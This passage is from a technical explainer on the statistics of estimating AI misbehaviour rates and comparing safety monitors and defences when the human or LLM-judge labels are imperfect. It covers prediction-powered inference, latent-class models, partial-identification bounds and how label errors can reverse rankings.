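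This makes judges less useful as models become safer. If a model behaves well 99% of the time, a judge has to be right more than 99% of the time to save more than half of the human labels. Even a highly accurate judge may save no labels. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, a judge that flags a random 1% of outputs is right 98% of the time and has no overall bias, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

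Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were usually smaller than the theoretical limit. On MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, savings exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

#### When the sample comes from different outputs

PPI gives a biased estimate if the small sample doesn't represent the outputs being evaluated. Suppose a team reuses human labels from an earlier version of its model that misbehaved 30% of the time. The judge flags 30.5% of that version's outputs, so it appears to overestimate the rate by only half a percentage point. When the judge flags 12% of the new version's outputs, PPI subtracts that half point and gives 11.5%, but the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 8.2%.

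Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. But it gives the right answer here only because the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same across models, and Fiedler's biology results show how much they can differ. With fresh labels for each model, PPI was the only method in that comparison to put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true 4.8. A team that can afford new human labels should use them on outputs from the model it is testing.

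### Several imperfect labellers and no truth

Without trusted labels, evaluators can try to estimate each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method, a latent-class model that treats the true label as a hidden category. *AGORA* (2026) describes the version for language-model judges. Each category has a probability, and each judge has a table of how likely it is to give each label to an item in each category. The method finds the values that make the observed labels most likely.

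Suppose three judges label a large set of transcripts, with these results:

| Judges that flag the transcript | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7% |
| 2 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 0 | 58.3% |

A majority vote would put the share of bad transcripts at 21.7%. If the judges have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the table fits a true rate of 20% with judges that are right 90% of the time. For example, all three flag a transcript with probability

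0.20 × 0.9³ + 0.80 × 0.1³ = 0.147

The table is also consistent with a true rate of 80% and judges that are wrong 90% of the time, so evaluators have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

Two judges can be enough if there are two sets of transcripts. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to compare two medical tests on two populations without knowing who was ill. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the probability that both tests are positive:

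P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity, and *p* is the share of the population with the disease. Similar equations cover the other combinations of results. Each of the two populations provides three independent frequencies, so there are six frequencies for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates.

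The disease rate has to differ between the two populations, the tests have to work equally well in both, and the tests' errors have to be independent. A safety team could use transcripts from ordinary users as one population and transcripts from attackers as the other. The rates of misbehaviour would surely differ, but the attackers' transcripts may be harder to label, in which case the judges would not work equally well in both populations.

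#### What happens when labellers share mistakes

The requirement that mistakes be independent is the hardest to meet. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often measure the same substance, or all miss mild cases. Language-model judges may likewise all miss subtle misbehaviour.

Suppose 20% of transcripts are bad, and 5% of all transcripts are misleading, meaning they look clean when they are bad or bad when they are clean. Three judges go by appearances and make other mistakes independently, so each is right 90% of the time. The latent-class model will estimate that 23% of transcripts are bad and that the judges are right 94% of the time. These estimates describe how the transcripts look, because the model counts every shared mistake as a correct label. Adding more judges of the same kind would make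 the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Asking one judge the same question several times doesn't provide independent labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers for every model and prompt it tested, which made a standard latent-class model biased and overconfident. It proposes a model with an extra parameter for the correlation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that voting has a related limit, since disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all its members share.

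Still, a flawed latent-class model can be better than none. In medical simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assuming independence, evaluators can't learn anything about the true rate of bad items from the labels alone. Any rate from 0% to 100% could produce the same votes, because the judges might vote the same way on bad and clean items. Assuming that bad items get at least as many flags as clean ones doesn't help, since judges that can't tell them apart also satisfy that assumption.

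Evaluators can learn something if outside evidence sets a minimum for the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

(flagged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate / minimum sensitivity

If specificity is at least 0.95 and sensitivity is at least 0.90, a flagged rate of 12% means the true rate is between 7.4% and 13.3%. At a flagged rate of 4%, where Rogan-Gladen gave a negative estimate, the range is 0% to 4.4%. These bounds hold however the mistakes are related. In a test on toxic comments, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer roughly halved the width of the range by recording which of three models had flagged each comment instead of just counting the flags.

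### Certifying a model as better than people

Evaluators can sometimes show that a classifier is more accurate than people even when nobody knows the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) uses people's labels to set an upper bound on human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

If two people are both right, they agree. Two people whose accuracy is *a* are both right at least a² of the time, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be. Their agreement rate is therefore at least a², which gives

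average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

If people agree 81% of the time, they are right at most 90% of the time on average. For the model, the bound is

model accuracy ≥ agreement with the human majority

This assumes that, on items the majority gets wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. If so, a model that matches the majority 92% of the time is right at least 92% of the time, and so beats the average person.

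The researchers checked both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes with known answers, and both held. They then applied the method to published results for models from 2015 to 2020. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average human accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a stricter calculation. The model SemBERT matched the human labels 91.9% of the time, and the confidence that it beat the average person was over 99.9%. On a smaller set of film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, the best model had a similar lead, but the confidence was only 62%.

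A model that learns people's mistakes violates the assumption behind the lower bound on its accuracy. In the earlier example of labellers who passed transcripts with tidy summaries, the ceiling model matched 100% of the labels but was right 90% of the time, so the method would certify it as perfect. Xu, Walder and Xu recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of correct labels where possible, but people can't supply such labels for tasks too hard for them to evaluate.

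### Only a limit on the label error rate

Sometimes evaluators know only that at most a share *e* of the labels is wrong. By the earlier formula for shared errors, one system's measured lead over another is then real if it exceeds 2*e*, apart from sampling error.

Take two monitors, A and B, that give yes-or-no verdicts on the same transcripts. Wrong labels affect the difference between them only where they disagree. Correcting one of these labels takes a point from one monitor and gives it to the other, so the total change is at most 2e:

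observed difference − 2e ≤ true difference ≤ observed difference + 2e

Suppose monitor A matches 860 of 1,000 labels and monitor B matches 820, giving A a 4-point lead. They disagree on 100 transcripts, where the labels match A on 70 and B on 30. If 20 of those 70 labels are wrong, each monitor is right on 50 of the 100 and they are tied. If 21 are wrong, B is ahead. A's lead can therefore reverse once more than 2% of all the labels are wrong, if all the errors favour A.

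Errors can be concentrated in this way if the labels come from a weaker model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely when every evaluated classifier is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One model gets those 90 and 2 others right, so it shares 8 of the judge's mistakes and matches 98 of its labels. A better model gets those 90 and 7 others right, so it shares only 3 mistakes and matches 93 labels. The better model scores lower because each correct answer beyond the 90 disagrees with the judge's label.

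They conclude that accurate judges may not be enough to rank leading models. Confirming a gap of one or two points would require a judge that is correct on more than 99% of each model's outputs.

Evaluators can do much better by choosing which labels to check. In the example with two monitors, only the 100 transcripts on which they disagree can affect the difference between their scores, so the comparison is sound if experts relabel those correctly. Errors in the other 900 labels still affect each monitor's own score.

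### One reported gap under different assumptions

Suppose a developer reports that a defence has reduced the share of bad outputs from 12% to 8%, according to the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. If the ceiling is a perfectly safe model, the defence seems to close a third of the headroom.

If those error rates are exact and apply both before and after the defence, the true rates are 8.2% and 3.5%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives a shortcut for differences. The false alarms cancel, so

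observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The true gap is 4/0.85, or 4.7 points, and the defence closes 57% of the headroom. If the judge labelled 10,000 outputs each time, and people measured its error rates on 100 bad and 100 clean outputs, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3.6 to 5.8 points. This interval is much narrower than the one for a single rate because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both rates by almost the same amount.

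The earlier warning about defences that change how a model writes applies here too. If the judge's specificity on the defended model's outputs is 0.98 instead of 0.95, the true rate after the defence is 6.8% and the gap is only 1.4 points.

A developer who doesn't know the exact error rates can use bounds instead. The judge in this example is wrong on a little over 5% of outputs, so the last row assumes an upper bound of 5.5%. The judge labels a different set of outputs before and after the defence, so the two measured rates could each be off by up to 5.5 points, in opposite directions.

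| What the developer assumes about the judge | True rate before | True rate after | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is always right | 12% | 8% | 33% |
| Sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95 | 8.2% | 3.5% | 57% |
| Sensitivity is at least 0.90 and specificity at least 0.95 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 3.2% to 8.9% | −21% to 76% |
| At most 5.5% of its labels are wrong | 6.5% to 17.5% | 2.5% to 13.5% | −108% to 86% |

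Under the last two assumptions, the defence could have made the model worse. If the only assumption is a limit on the label error rate, that limit would have to be below 2% to guarantee that a 4-point reduction is real.
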